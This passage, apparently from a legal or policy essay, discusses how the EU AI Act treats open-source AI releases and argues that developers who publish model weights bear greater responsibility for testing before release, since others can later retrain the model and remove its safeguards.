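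The AI Act partly accounts for these limits. It exempts AI systems released under free and open-source licences unless they are high-risk, banned or subject to the Act's transparency rules, so the new ban on sexual deepfakes can apply to an open release. Under the preamble to the European Union amendment, a company that keeps control of its system through a website or platform may have to monitor misuse. Also under the preamble, the steps expected after someone defeats the safeguards depend on how the developer released the system.

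That should not be a reason to expect less care from developers who publish weights. They can act only before release, because other people can retrain the model afterwards and remove its safeguards. If the company in version B had published its model for download, the manager could not have blocked questions about doses after the first death. A court would then have good reason to ask for more testing before release and to be less willing to accept an error the company already knew about.
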